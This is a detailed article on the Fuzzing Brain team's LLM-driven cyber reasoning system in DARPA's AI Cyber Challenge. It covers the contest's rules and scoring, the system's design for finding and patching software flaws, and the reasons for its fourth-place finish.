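# Jeff Huang's team all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, 2024–2025

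## What was the AI Cyber Challenge, and what did DARPA and ARPA-H want from it?

all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain, or the Fuzzing Brain team for short, was a group of academics and students centred on Texas A&M University. It competed in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a two-year US government contest to build software that finds and repairs security flaws with no human help. Jeff Huang led the team; he was then an associate professor of computer science and engineering, according to Texas A&M University's *Texas A&M Team Advances to DARPA AIxCC Finals* (2024). Seven teams reached the final, and Huang's came fourth, as Sheng, Xu and colleagues report in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), the team's own paper on its system.

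The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops new technology for the US military, ran AIxCC from the start. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, joined as a second backer in March 2024.

DARPA announced the competition on 9 August 2023 at Black Hat USA, a security conference in Las Vegas. DARPA (2023) initially planned a qualifying event, a semifinal for up to 20 teams and a final for up to five. *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (DARPA, 2024) instead allowed every registered team to enter the semifinal and up to seven to advance to the final. The organisers picked the seven finalists from 42 teams in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas.

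For the final, DARPA scheduled three unscored exhibition rounds for April, May and June 2025 and opened the scored round on 26 June. The scored round ran for about 143 hours, and DARPA announced the results at DEF CON on 8 August, more than a month after it ended.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were partners from the start. For the final, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every team technical support and $50,000 in language-model credits, while Microsoft supplied expertise. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a project of the Linux Foundation, advised the organisers on how to make the challenges realistic. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America's Critical Software* (2023), OpenSSF was also to help put the winning code to use immediately.

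DARPA had run a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, in 2014–2016. It also used fully automatic systems to tackle software flaws, but those systems attacked and defended custom-made compiled programs on a special operating system. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, an analysis of AIxCC that Huang co-wrote, call AIxCC a "spiritual successor" to the earlier contest. They stress that AIxCC differed by using the source code of real projects and letting teams use large language models.

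### What the two agencies wanted

DARPA's case for the challenge began with open-source software, which anyone may read, copy and change. Banks, power grids and hospitals all run on it, and volunteers write much of it. In its launch release, DARPA cited a Linux Foundation figure that roughly 80% of modern software stacks include open-source code. It also argued that critical infrastructure was especially exposed because nobody had tools that could secure systems at scale.

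DARPA made its argument about labour and money most plainly on the day of the results, when its director, Stephen Winchell, called current methods of finding and patching flaws "slow, expensive". He said that they depended on a limited workforce while adversaries used AI to amplify their attacks (*AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, 2025). In 2023 DARPA had written about malicious actors and weak tools but not about attackers using AI, so that point looks like a later addition. Winchell's remark is therefore better evidence of why the agency valued the results than of why it started the competition.

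DARPA presented success as uncertain. Perri Adams, who managed the programme at its launch, began her forecast of its results with "If successful". Her successor, Andrew Carney, told DARPA (2024) a few weeks before the semifinal results that the event would help answer "is this working?" After the results came in, he told DARPA (2024) that "we didn't know if our hypothesis would be proven". The hypothesis was that AI systems could repair flaws as well as spot them.

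Some evidence supports these claims of early doubt, which are easy to make after a success. Carney's July question came before the results. Kathleen Fisher, who directed the DARPA office responsible, recalled in DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025) that people in the field had started out "pretty skeptical" and had expected traditional program analysis to win.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets out formal objectives for the final that are more commercial in tone. DARPA wanted to help start a new generation of software companies, draw people into security careers, get open-source projects to adopt AI-driven analysis, and produce at least one application fit for real use.

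ARPA-H joined seven months after the launch with a narrower aim than DARPA's. It wanted tools for hospitals, pharmacies and medical devices, and it offered money and its knowledge of health care to steer the competition that way. When DARPA (2024) announced the partnership, ARPA-H's director, Renee Wegrzyn, said that off-the-shelf tools "aren't cutting it" and that patients' data and access to care needed better protection. The announcement also mentioned the federal investigation of that winter's cyberattack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims.

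By August 2025, ARPA-H was citing the danger to patients' lives as a reason for the challenge. *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* reports a 300% rise in ransomware attacks on US health care over a decade, and links such attacks to diverted ambulances and patients, an 81% increase in cardiac arrest cases and the permanent closure of some hospitals. Jennifer Roberts, who directs ARPA-H's Resilient Systems Office, said in the DARPA podcast that hospitals are harder to secure than most places because they depend on a great variety of devices that must work around the clock.

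AIxCC's benefit to patients is fairly indirect, though. Repairing open-source code closes one way into a hospital's network, but ransomware gangs also get in with stolen passwords, which code repairs won't fix.

### One small flaw, from discovery to repair

An example helps explain the competition's vocabulary. A hypothetical C program stores a list of eight temperature readings. It accepts files over a network, each containing a number, and prints the reading with that number. The programmer forgot to check whether the number is within the list. If a file asks for reading 12, the program reads past the end of the list and prints whatever is stored there, which might be meaningless or might be part of a password. Because an outsider chooses the number, this mistake is a vulnerability and not just a bug.

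*Fuzzing* finds such mistakes by running the program on enormous numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. Eventually, one of the inputs will contain a number above eight. Sending every input over a network would be slow, so a tester writes a *harness*, a few lines of code that pass each input directly to the part of the program being tested.

A C program that reads slightly past the end of a list often keeps running, so the fuzzing tool has no failure to detect. A *sanitizer*, a checker that the compiler builds into the program, makes such errors detectable. AddressSanitizer, one of the sanitizers that AIxCC used, halts the program when it accesses memory it should not and reports where this happened.

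The file that requests reading 12 is a *proof of vulnerability*, or PoV, which is an input that triggers the flaw and causes a failure other people can reproduce. In AIxCC, a system submitted the bytes of the input and named the harness and any sanitizer that went with it. The organisers then ran the input themselves and rejected any PoV that did not reliably cause a crash. They gave no points for a PoV that only exposed a fault in the harness.

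A *patch* is a change to the code that removes the vulnerability and keeps the program working as intended. In this example, one line that rejects any number outside the range from one to eight would be enough. A line that rejects only the number 12 would block this particular PoV, but a file requesting reading 13 would still trigger the vulnerability. To catch such narrow fixes, the organisers of the final tested patches against valid PoVs from all the teams and against their own.

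The organisers ran functional tests to check that patched programs still worked, since a patch that made a program refuse every request would be safe but useless. DARPA also warned teams against what it called "Superman defenses", such as deleting every instruction that frees memory to fix a flaw in which a program frees the same memory twice.

Systems in AIxCC could score on two kinds of flaw. If the organisers had deleted the check from a sound program, the flaw would be a *seeded vulnerability*. If the original programmer had forgotten the check and nobody knew it was missing until a system found the flaw, it would be a *zero-day*.

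The same slip would do less harm in Java, the competition's other language, because Java automatically checks that a program stays within the bounds of a list. Java flaws tend to arise where a program passes an outsider's text to a sensitive operation, such as opening a file or running a command, so a fuzzing tool for Java needs checks that detect when this happens.

### How the aims shaped the rules

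DARPA required every entry to be fully autonomous, because a tool that needs a skilled operator does little to relieve a shortage of skilled people. It called each entry a *cyber reasoning system*, or CRS. When a round opened, the organisers cut off every team's access to its own machines, and from then on the CRS had to accept tasks, manage its cloud computers and decide what to submit. It could reach the competition's server, approved commercial language models and the material it needed to build the software under test, but little else on the internet. The exhibition rounds imposed the same conditions, which gave teams three chances to find failures before the results counted.

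The organisers wanted practical tools, so they used real software. Zhang and colleagues list 24 open-source projects in the scored part of the final, 14 in C and ten in Java. They included curl, which transfers data over networks, and Wireshark, a network analyser with about 4.9 million lines of code. All the challenges used the conventions of OSS-Fuzz, an existing service that fuzzes open-source projects, so harnesses and build tools were already available. The organisers wrote most of the 63 seeded vulnerabilities by hand. They modelled these on past flaws instead of copying them, because a language model might have been trained on the originals.

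The choice of projects partly reflects ARPA-H's influence. The organisers began with a list of software important to infrastructure and health care, and three of the Java projects are clearly medical: dcm4che and Dicoogle, which handle medical images, and a tool for harmonising health-care data. None of the three contained a seeded vulnerability, so a system could score on them only by finding a zero-day. The final therefore gave limited evidence of how well the systems performed on medical code.

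The competition's aim showed most clearly in its scoring, which made a patch worth three times as much as a PoV. Carney said on the podcast that he had spent most of his career finding vulnerabilities and was glad others worked on it, but that the gap was in repair. Zhang and colleagues give the same reasoning from a developer's perspective, writing that a patch resolves the problem, whereas a PoV only demonstrates it.

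The organisers also corrected a rule that had worked against this aim by letting a patch score without a PoV in the final. In the semifinal, a system could submit a patch only for a flaw it had already proved with its own PoV, which disadvantaged systems that were good at repairing flaws but weak at finding them.

DARPA's rules required finalists to release both their semifinal and final systems under a recognised open-source licence within two weeks of the end of the final. This was a condition of competing in the final and of accepting prize money from either stage. If a team failed to publish its systems, DARPA could do so instead.

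The rule exempted intellectual property that existed before the competition's kickoff in March 2024, as well as third-party commercial products. The second exemption covered the commercial language models that the finalists' systems relied on, so anyone can download such a system for free but has to pay for a model to run it as its makers did.

### What a system had to do in the final

The organisers modelled the tasks on ordinary open-source development. According to lkmidas (2025), a member of a finalist team, a CRS received two archives for each challenge, one with the source code and one with the tools to build and run it. Every challenge had a deadline. Of the 53 challenges, 48 came with harnesses and counted towards the score.

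Sixteen of those were *full scans*, in which any flaw in the codebase counted if an input could reach it through a harness. Maintainers might want a similar check before they release a new version.

The other 32 were *delta scans*. In these, the CRS also received a file listing a recent change to the code, and it had to find flaws that the change had introduced or exposed. A change can expose a flaw without touching the faulty line. Suppose the temperature program had always contained the unchecked lookup, but behind a setting that was switched off. A change that switches the setting on makes the flaw reachable, so the flaw counts. A CRS that read only the changed lines would miss it.

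During a challenge the organisers might also send a *SARIF report*. SARIF, the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format, is a standard way to record the findings of tools that inspect code without running it. These tools raise many false alarms, which waste maintainers' time. A report might, for example, flag a line where the temperature program supposedly reads past the end of its list. The CRS had to assess whether the report was correct and submit a written justification, with no PoV to use as evidence unless it had found one itself. The organisers sent 13 reports in the final, eight true and five false.

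The last task was *bundling*. A maintainer who receives a crashing input, a patch and an automated alert needs to know whether all three concern the same flaw. A CRS could submit a bundle linking at least two of them. In the example, the bundle would link the file requesting reading 12 to the line that checks the number, and to the SARIF report if there was one. A correct bundle earned extra points and a wrong one lost points, so there was good reason to leave out uncertain matches.

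## How did the team qualify, and what did it build for the final?

The Fuzzing Brain team qualified in August 2024, when the organisers ran nearly 40 systems on copies of five open-source programs seeded with a total of 59 vulnerabilities. The programs were the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite3, the automated build and test tool Jenkins, and the document text extractor Apache Tika. Together, the systems found 22 of the vulnerabilities (37%) and patched 15 (25%), according to Carney's slides for the final results, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. DARPA counted 11 patches for C programs and four for Java. The systems also found one real bug, in SQLite3, which Wheeler (2024), in *AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) semi-final results from DEF CON 32 (2024)*, credited to Team Atlanta, a group based at the Georgia Institute of Technology.

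The totals look low partly because the limits were tight. According to Theori's *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024), each system had four hours per project, three mid-sized computers and $100 of language-model credits. Theori, a security company that also reached the final, calculated that running the Linux kernel's source code once through the cheapest available model would cost about $130, so no system could simply read everything. Systems also had to identify the code change that introduced each flaw.

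Published counts of the entrants range from 39 to more than 90. The Record's *DARPA awards $14 million to semifinal winners of AI code review competition* reports that more than 90 teams were in the running at first and 39 remained by the semifinal, which explains most of the range. DARPA's "nearly 40" systems and the "40 teams" in Texas A&M University's announcement are presumably the same 39, rounded. No published explanation accounts for the 42 teams that Zhang and colleagues count. The 42 may include a few teams that registered but never submitted a working system, though that is a guess.

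The Fuzzing Brain team finished in the top seven in the semifinal, which earned it $2 million and a year to improve its system. Its score and rank are not public. AIxCC listed the seven finalists alphabetically and stated only that each had to find more than one vulnerability, in more than one class. Another finalist, Theori, says it came first. Texas A&M named Nginx as an example of the software that Huang's system could repair, but gave no figures.

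### The team in 2024 and 2025

At the semifinal, Huang's team included two Texas A&M students, Ze Sheng and Neha Manghnani, as well as Heqing Huang of City University of Hong Kong and an industry expert whom the university did not name.

The team had grown by the final. In September 2025 Sheng and colleagues listed six members at Texas A&M: Jeff Huang, Ze Sheng, Qingxiao Xu, Jianwei Huang, Matthew Woodcock and Guofei Gu. Heqing Huang was still a member, and Alastair Donaldson of Imperial College London had joined. The list no longer included Manghnani or anyone from industry.

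The budget had grown far more than the team. For the scored final, each finalist had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing, on top of its language-model credits. That was enough to run a huge number of attempts at once and accept that most would fail, which is roughly what FuzzingBrain did.

### One task, from arrival to submission

Suppose FuzzingBrain receives a delta scan of the temperature program described earlier, and the recent change deleted the check on the reading number. The system has six hours to find and repair the flaw. It would have 12 hours for a full scan.

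The *web service* receives the task and coordinates the rest of the system. It compiles the program once for every combination of harness and sanitizer. Dropbear, a remote-login program, has 17 harnesses, which with three sanitizers each make more than 50 combinations. The web service assigns each combination to a *worker*, which handles only that one. In the final, FuzzingBrain had about 100 virtual machines, each with 32 to 192 processor cores, and nearly all of them were workers.

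Meanwhile, the *static analysis service* examines the code without running it to find which functions an input can reach through each harness, and by what route. In the example, it would report a route from the harness, through the code that reads the file, to the code that looks up the temperature. It also gives workers the source code of any function they request.

This was hard to build for C. The tool that mapped calls between functions often ran for more than an hour or ran out of memory, so the team cut down oversized inputs and stopped the tool if it hadn't finished within ten minutes, in which case the service returned an empty result. Java was easier because the team could use CodeQL, a mature code-analysis tool, and the analysis took under five minutes on typical projects.

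#### Finding the flaw

FuzzingBrain had ten strategies for producing PoVs: two for delta scans, six for full scans, one that started from a SARIF report and one for software without a harness. Each was a separate Python program, so one could crash without stopping the others.

The simplest delta-scan strategy gives a language model the recent change and the harness's source code. The model replies with a short program that writes an input file. The worker runs that program, passes the file to the harness once, and checks whether the sanitizer reports an error.

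The first attempt may well fail, for example because the file has the wrong format and the temperature program rejects it before looking anything up. The worker then sends the model the harness's output and a record of which functions ran and which way the program went at each branch, with three lines of code on either side of the branch. The model can then infer that its file never reached the lookup, and correct the format. If the next file contains a request for reading 12, AddressSanitizer halts the program and the worker has its PoV.

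A more elaborate strategy prompts the model for five input files at a time. It focuses the model on one type of weakness after another, from a list of ten for C and 15 for Java, and supplies the full source of every function that the change touched. It can try up to 20 routes to those functions one by one, then make a last attempt with all the routes together.

Full scans are harder because no recent change points to the flaw. FuzzingBrain first discarded every function that the harness could not reach, which typically cut thousands of candidates to a manageable number. Language models then ranked the remaining functions by how likely they were to contain a vulnerability. Even so, Sheng and colleagues said at DEF CON that the search space "remained enormous".

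Each strategy had 30 minutes and a list of five models: two Claude models from Anthropic, two OpenAI models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had up to five attempts by default before the strategy moved on to the next. The system also switched models when a provider was overloaded or returned an error. The team wrote its own software for this switching because it had found existing products unreliable under heavy load.

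The choice of model mattered a great deal. The team ran its system on 19 delta scans with one model at a time:

| Model | PoVs found, of 19 | Patches, of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 | 19 |
| o4-mini | 18 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 7 |

GPT-4o did worst in this test, yet Carney lists it among the three models that FuzzingBrain used most in the final. This suggests that the system used a relatively weak model for many of its attempts, though the team's paper describes the model in the final as the latest ChatGPT version of GPT-4o, which may have differed from the one tested.

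The team also tried models that anyone can download, including Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. In a test on 14 flaws in Nginx, Google's commercial model Gemini 2.0 Flash located 11, while the best of the three downloadable models on the team's chart located eight. The team decided that the results did not justify a switch and that it had no time to train such models further.

#### Repairing it

Once a worker had a PoV, it started several patching processes in parallel. FuzzingBrain had 13 patching strategies, ten of which required a PoV. Those ten consisted of five approaches, each with one version for delta scans and another for full scans.

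All ten follow the same basic procedure. Each one picks out the functions that may be at fault and fetches their source code. A language model then rewrites each function in full, FuzzingBrain puts the new version into the program, and Git, a standard tool for tracking changes to code, works out which lines differ. The team chose this method after finding that models often got the line numbers wrong when they wrote the patch file themselves.

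The approaches differ mainly in how they pick the functions. One lets a model choose them, while another takes every function in the recent change, which saves time but misses any flaw that the change merely exposed. The other three combine both methods. One of these adds a record of the program's execution after a failed patch, and another supplies sample repairs for the same type of flaw and lets the model request more source code.

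FuzzingBrain was then supposed to check that each patch applied cleanly, that the patched program compiled, that the PoV no longer worked, and that the program passed its functional tests where these were available. If a patch failed, the model received the error messages and tried again. Zhang and colleagues report that the system used one PoV while drafting a patch and up to five before submitting it. In the scored final, however, a programming error stopped the PoV check from working for many patches.

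Models often failed the functional tests, with narrow fixes that blocked the PoV but broke something else.

#### Patching without a PoV

The remaining three strategies were versions of *XPatch*, which tries to repair a flaw that FuzzingBrain has failed to prove. It starts only if half the time, three hours in the example, has passed without a PoV.

For a delta scan, XPatch gives a model all the functions the change modified. For a full scan, models score every reachable function from one to ten, and XPatch keeps up to five that score at least seven. A model then rewrites the suspect functions.

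Without a PoV, XPatch cannot test whether a patch has fixed the flaw, so it runs libFuzzer, a standard fuzzing tool, on the patched program for 60 seconds and rejects the patch if the program crashes. Zhang and colleagues give the time as 25 seconds and add that a language model also reviewed these patches. The test is weak because XPatch starts only after hours in which neither the language models nor libFuzzer has found a crash, so another minute without one is likely whether or not the patch works. It can catch a patch that breaks the program in some new and obvious way, but not much else.

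Two other finalists, Theori and Lacrosse, also submitted patches without PoVs. Team Atlanta's system could do this too, but the team switched the feature off before the final to avoid accuracy penalties, according to *AIxCC finals*, a comparison that Trail of Bits, another finalist, published shortly before the results.

#### Deciding what to submit

Several workers may find the same flaw through different harnesses, so the *submission service* collects their results and removes duplicates before anything goes to the organisers. If two PoVs crash the program at the same line, it keeps only one. If they crash at different lines, three language models compare the crash reports, and the service discards the second PoV when at least two classify the flaws as the same.

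The rules for patches are looser, because the first patch for a vulnerability may be wrong and a second might earn the points. The service drops a patch that differs from an earlier one by fewer than ten single-character edits, or that arrives within three seconds of another patch for the same PoV. It allows at most five patches per vulnerability and three XPatches per task.

The same service judged SARIF reports by looking for a PoV that matched the report, and it could also take a majority vote among three models. Zhang and colleagues found that the system only ever submitted the verdict "correct", so it could not earn points for recognising a false report. For bundling, the service linked each patch to the PoV it came from and added a SARIF report if one matched.

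### A fuzzing brain with very little fuzzing

Despite the team's name, FuzzingBrain did hardly any ordinary fuzzing. The team joked about this at DEF CON by showing the notice libFuzzer prints when run on fixed inputs, which begins "NOTE: fuzzing was not performed". libFuzzer, the system's only fuzzing tool, ran alongside the language models and used their failed inputs as starting points, on the theory that a file that nearly causes a crash may need only a small change. The system deleted these files after ten minutes to keep them from piling up.

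Trail of Bits called the team's approach the most "AI-forward" of the seven and estimated that about 90% of its PoVs came directly from language models. It based this on interviews and had not seen the code. It also thought that FuzzingBrain used ordinary fuzzing only after the models had failed, but the team's paper says the two ran in parallel. Trail of Bits was right that the team relied heavily on models, and the paper attributes an even larger share of the PoVs in rehearsal to them.

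42-b3yond-6ug, a team based at Northwestern University, did nearly the opposite. Its system relied on ordinary fuzzing and program analysis to find flaws and used language models for supporting jobs, such as writing the fuzzers' first inputs.

Team Atlanta combined both methods on a much larger scale. It ran several independent bug-finding modules that shared promising inputs, and it used its own fuzzing tools alongside the standard ones. It also used *concolic execution*, which tracks the conditions an input meets as it runs through a program and calculates a new input that would take a different branch. For repairs, it had eight patching agents, including some that other developers had built for general programming.

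FuzzingBrain was simpler than Team Atlanta's system, and its variety came from its strategies and models rather than from different kinds of tools. The team later acknowledged that it had probably missed some PoVs by not using other fuzzing tools, such as AFL++ and Honggfuzz.

### What the exhibition rounds changed

The three exhibition rounds seemed to support the team's decision to rely on language models. Sheng and colleagues report that the system produced most PoVs and patches within the first 30 minutes, and that the models found nearly all the PoVs, while libFuzzer found only one or two. This is fairly weak evidence against fuzzing, because the team had put little effort into that part of the system, and a fuzzing tool that needs two hours to find a flaw adds nothing if a model has already found it in ten minutes.

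In one of the rounds, FuzzingBrain used up all its OpenAI credits. The team discovered that much of the money had gone to workers that could not succeed, however good the model was, because their harness could not reach the vulnerable code.

The team responded by cutting the number of combinations and the time spent on each:

- It stopped using UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, which detects errors such as arithmetic overflow, and used MemorySanitizer, which detects reads of uninitialised memory, only on projects with ten harnesses or fewer. AddressSanitizer had detected most of the flaws in the rehearsals.
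- It limited each worker's use of language models to 60 minutes, or 45 if another worker had already found a PoV in the same project.
- It stopped libFuzzer after half the task's time at the latest, to free processors for other work.

The team acknowledged that it might lose points by dropping sanitizers, and the final did include a vulnerability that needed one of them, UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer. It was seeded in dav1d, a video decoder, and only Trail of Bits found it.

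Other faults were ordinary programming mistakes. During the second exhibition round, FuzzingBrain submitted many false PoVs because strategies running in parallel saved their input files in the same folder under the same name. After one strategy saved a working input, another would overwrite it with a failed one, which the system then submitted as proof. The team fixed this by giving each process its own location for files.

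In one round, the submission service froze after a few hours because parts of the program were each waiting for another to release shared data. The team rewrote the way those parts shared data. In another case, a critical service failed because someone had not updated its access keys, which the team kept in four separate files.

Some of these faults may have been harder to find because language models generated more than 90% of the code, through an AI programming tool called Cursor. In a year, the small academic team produced about 50,000 lines of Go, which ran the services, and another 50,000 of Python, which contained the strategies. Sheng and colleagues found that debugging became significantly harder because they did not know the code as well as if they had written it themselves.

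## Why did the team finish fourth?

The Fuzzing Brain team came fourth mainly because too few of its patches worked. Its system found as many vulnerabilities as the second-place system but repaired fewer of them, and it submitted dozens of patches that earned no points.

The organisers divided the 143 hours of the scored final into seven phases and released each phase's tasks together. There were 53 challenges in total, of which 48 were scored, and those 48 contained 63 seeded vulnerabilities. Sheng and colleagues give the number of challenges as 60, which matches neither count.

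The table shows each team's points after deductions for inaccuracy, using scores that Zhang and colleagues took from the organisers' database. The last column is calculated from accuracy rates in the same study.

| Team | PoVs | Patches | SARIF | Bundles | Total | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 | 31 of 37 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 | 19 of 24 |
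| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 | 20 of 63 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 | 14 of 60 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 | 11 of 11 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 | 3 of 4 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 1 of 3 |

### How the organisers calculated a score

A PoV was worth up to two points, a patch up to six and a correct verdict on a SARIF report up to one. These values fell steadily with time, reaching half at the deadline. For a PoV or a patch, the organisers multiplied the full value by

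τ = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time).

A bundle that correctly linked a PoV to a patch earned half of their combined value. Adding the right SARIF report earned up to three more points. A bundle with a wrong link lost points.

The organisers then multiplied each challenge's total by the accuracy multiplier, 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of counted submissions that were correct. A system with 90% accuracy lost almost nothing, while one with 50% lost about 6% of its score and one with 40% lost 13%. Sheng and colleagues print the formula as 1 − (1 − r)/4, presumably a typo. That version would double the loss at 50% accuracy.

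Suppose a system has 12 hours for a full scan of the temperature program. It submits a PoV after three hours, which earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points. It submits a patch after six hours, which earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points. A bundle linking the two earns half of their combined 6.25 points, or 3.125, for a total of 9.375.

If the system also submits five patches that don't work, only three of its eight submissions are correct. The multiplier falls to 1 − 0.625⁴, or about 0.847, which lowers the score by about 1.4 points, to about 7.94. One more successful patch with a correct bundle could add as many as ten points, so submitting several patches was reasonable as long as one of them worked.

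A working patch could still count as inaccurate. In its scoring guide for the finalists, AIxCC (2025) said it would choose the smallest set of a team's patches that fixed everything the team had fixed, and count any other patch as inaccurate. Patches that failed only the functional tests earned no points but did not affect accuracy. Duplicate PoVs that reproduced a crash did not affect accuracy either.

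### Where the team lost ground

The team earned nearly the same number of PoV points as Trail of Bits and only two fewer than Theori. It finished 57 points behind Theori overall, with patches accounting for about 33 of those points and bundles for 23. It did slightly better than both teams on SARIF reports.

Second-place Trail of Bits (2025) reported finding 28 vulnerabilities and patching 19. The Fuzzing Brain team also found 28, including six zero-days, but patched 14. It submitted 60 patches to get those 14 right, whereas Trail of Bits needed only 24 counted patches to get its 19.

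A missing patch usually meant a missing bundle too, and together they were worth five to ten points, depending on how quickly the system worked. The team had found 14 vulnerabilities that it did not repair. Six to 12 more successful repairs, each correctly bundled with an existing PoV, would have closed the gap to third place.

Five of the team's 13 bundles were wrong, out of eight wrong bundles across all the teams. Zhang and colleagues traced seven of those eight to patches that did not work and one to a real mismatch, so at least four of the team's five wrong bundles also came from failed patches.

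The team also missed bundle points on at least some of its working patches, since it had 14 correct patches but only eight correct bundles. One possible reason is that FuzzingBrain, unlike Theori's system, never linked an XPatch (a patch made without a PoV) to a PoV that it found later.

More surprisingly, nearly all of the gap to third place came from Java patches and the bundles that depended on them. In C, the team scored 100.2 points, close to Theori's 104.4. In Java, it scored 53.5 to Theori's 106.3, even though it was nearly as good at finding Java flaws. Its Java patches earned less than half as much as Theori's, and its Java bundles lost more points than they gained.

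The pattern was reversed against Trail of Bits, with most of the gap in C. Part of the problem in C was finding flaws. The team's C PoVs earned 22.6 points, compared with 31.0 for Trail of Bits and 49.1 for 42-b3yond-6ug, which relied on ordinary fuzzing. In a follow-up paper, *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026), the team reports that its competition system found 14 of 40 vulnerabilities and Team Atlanta's found 29. The final had 40 seeded vulnerabilities in C, so these are probably the ones the team counted. The figures support the team's later view that it should have used more fuzzing tools.

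The system was at least quick. Carney named the team as the first to find a real flaw in C code and recognised it for scoring within five minutes of receiving a task. *Our Key Achievements*, a page on the team's website, also claims a badge for the most Java PoVs, although Theori's earned slightly more points.

### How much the accuracy penalty mattered

The team lost 13.5 points to inaccurate submissions, the second-largest deduction after Theori's 16.3. Carney's slides give the points for each category before the deduction, and the team's add up to 167.2. The deduction lowered its final score to 153.7, but the team would have finished fourth even without it, more than 40 points behind Theori and about 30 ahead of Shellphish.

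Theori's errors mattered more, because it would have finished second without the deduction. Instead, it finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits.

The Fuzzing Brain team lost about 8%, although the formula gives a loss of less than 5% for its overall accuracy, which Carney put at 53.77%. The organisers applied the multiplier to each challenge separately, so many errors on a challenge where a team had earned points lowered its score more than the same errors elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues found that the team's invalid patches came in bursts on one or two challenges.

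### What went wrong inside FuzzingBrain

FuzzingBrain failed to check many of its patches because a call to a Python function was missing a parameter. This made the Python processes that handled patching crash without reporting an error. The team discovered the programming error after the final.

The error probably lowered the team's score by more than the 13.5-point deduction. Without the check, the language model had no chance to correct a failed patch, and the system could submit that patch and use up one of its five attempts at the vulnerability. Several models had patched all 19 flaws in the team's own test on delta scans, so 14 repairs for 28 vulnerabilities probably reflect a faulty process more than a lack of ability, although the final's tasks may have been harder.

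Zhang and colleagues suggest that another cause was FuzzingBrain generating patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. Under the final's rules, five working patches for the same flaw would count as one correct submission and four incorrect ones.

The other teams' results fit this explanation. Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits, Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug all calculated the smallest set of patches that covered their known PoVs, and at least 75% of their counted patches were correct. For the three teams that did not do this, Fuzzing Brain, Theori and Lacrosse, at most a third were correct. But those three were also the only teams that submitted patches without PoVs, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of duplicates from the effect of guessing. For Fuzzing Brain, both probably added to the damage from the missing parameter.

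The team also reports that its system performed very well for three days and submitted nothing after the fourth day. If so, it was idle for roughly the last third of the final. The team suspects a serious crash but cannot identify it, because most of FuzzingBrain's logs were lost when the temporary cloud machines holding them were recycled after the competition.

This shutdown may not have been complete. Zhang and colleagues credit FuzzingBrain with seven correct SARIF verdicts, which must all concern true reports because it never judged a report false. Only five of the eight true reports belonged to the first five phases, so at least two of those verdicts would have to come from the last two phases, which probably began after the fourth day. Perhaps the workers stopped while the submission service, which could judge reports without them, kept running.

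The number of points the team lost to the shutdown is equally uncertain. The last phase contained seven seeded vulnerabilities, worth up to 84 points for PoVs, patches and the bundles linking them. That is more than the gap to third place, but six of the seven were in Wireshark, where Team Atlanta says other teams struggled. A working FuzzingBrain might have gained only a few points there.

### Other teams broke down too

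Most of the other systems also had serious failures, some of which helped the Fuzzing Brain team. Trail of Bits made no further progress after the third phase, and Theori made none after the fourth. Zhang and colleagues think the most likely trigger was a Wireshark challenge whose compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse produced more than 1,200 PoVs for a single vulnerability, and its main scheduling machine ran out of memory.

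The team was perhaps luckiest that a bug in 42-b3yond-6ug's submission code lost that system most of its patch points. 42-b3yond-6ug submitted 41 correct PoVs, 13 more than FuzzingBrain, and ten more successful patches with correct bundles would have put it ahead of FuzzingBrain. Shellphish, which finished 18 points behind in fifth place, also had problems, including a misconfigured language model budget.

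Even the winning team's system, Team Atlanta's, failed on every challenge based on POI, a Java library for Office documents. The team had also come close to a mistake much like the missing parameter. To avoid patching harnesses, its system ignored any file with "fuzz" in its path. A few hours before the deadline, the team noticed in a final test that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the names of the test projects, which would have stopped the system from patching anything in them. None of the projects in the final had such a name.

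Team Atlanta kept its bug-finding systems largely independent so that one could break without stopping the rest. FuzzingBrain's strategies were also separate programs, but they all depended on one copy each of the services that assigned work and handled submissions.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability explains most of the differences in score, and their tests with simpler tools support this. They ran ordinary fuzzers in parallel and tried two patching agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code. A single basic technique of this kind found roughly half the seeded vulnerabilities. The patching agents also repaired nine flaws that no system had patched in the competition, though they did so under laboratory conditions, where they did not have to share resources with dozens of other tasks.

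The competing systems still found 22 seeded vulnerabilities that parallel fuzzing missed. Fifteen were in delta scans, where the recent code change gave language models a strong hint. The study cites FuzzingBrain as evidence that language models made the difference, because it found several of the 22 using only language models and basic fuzzing.

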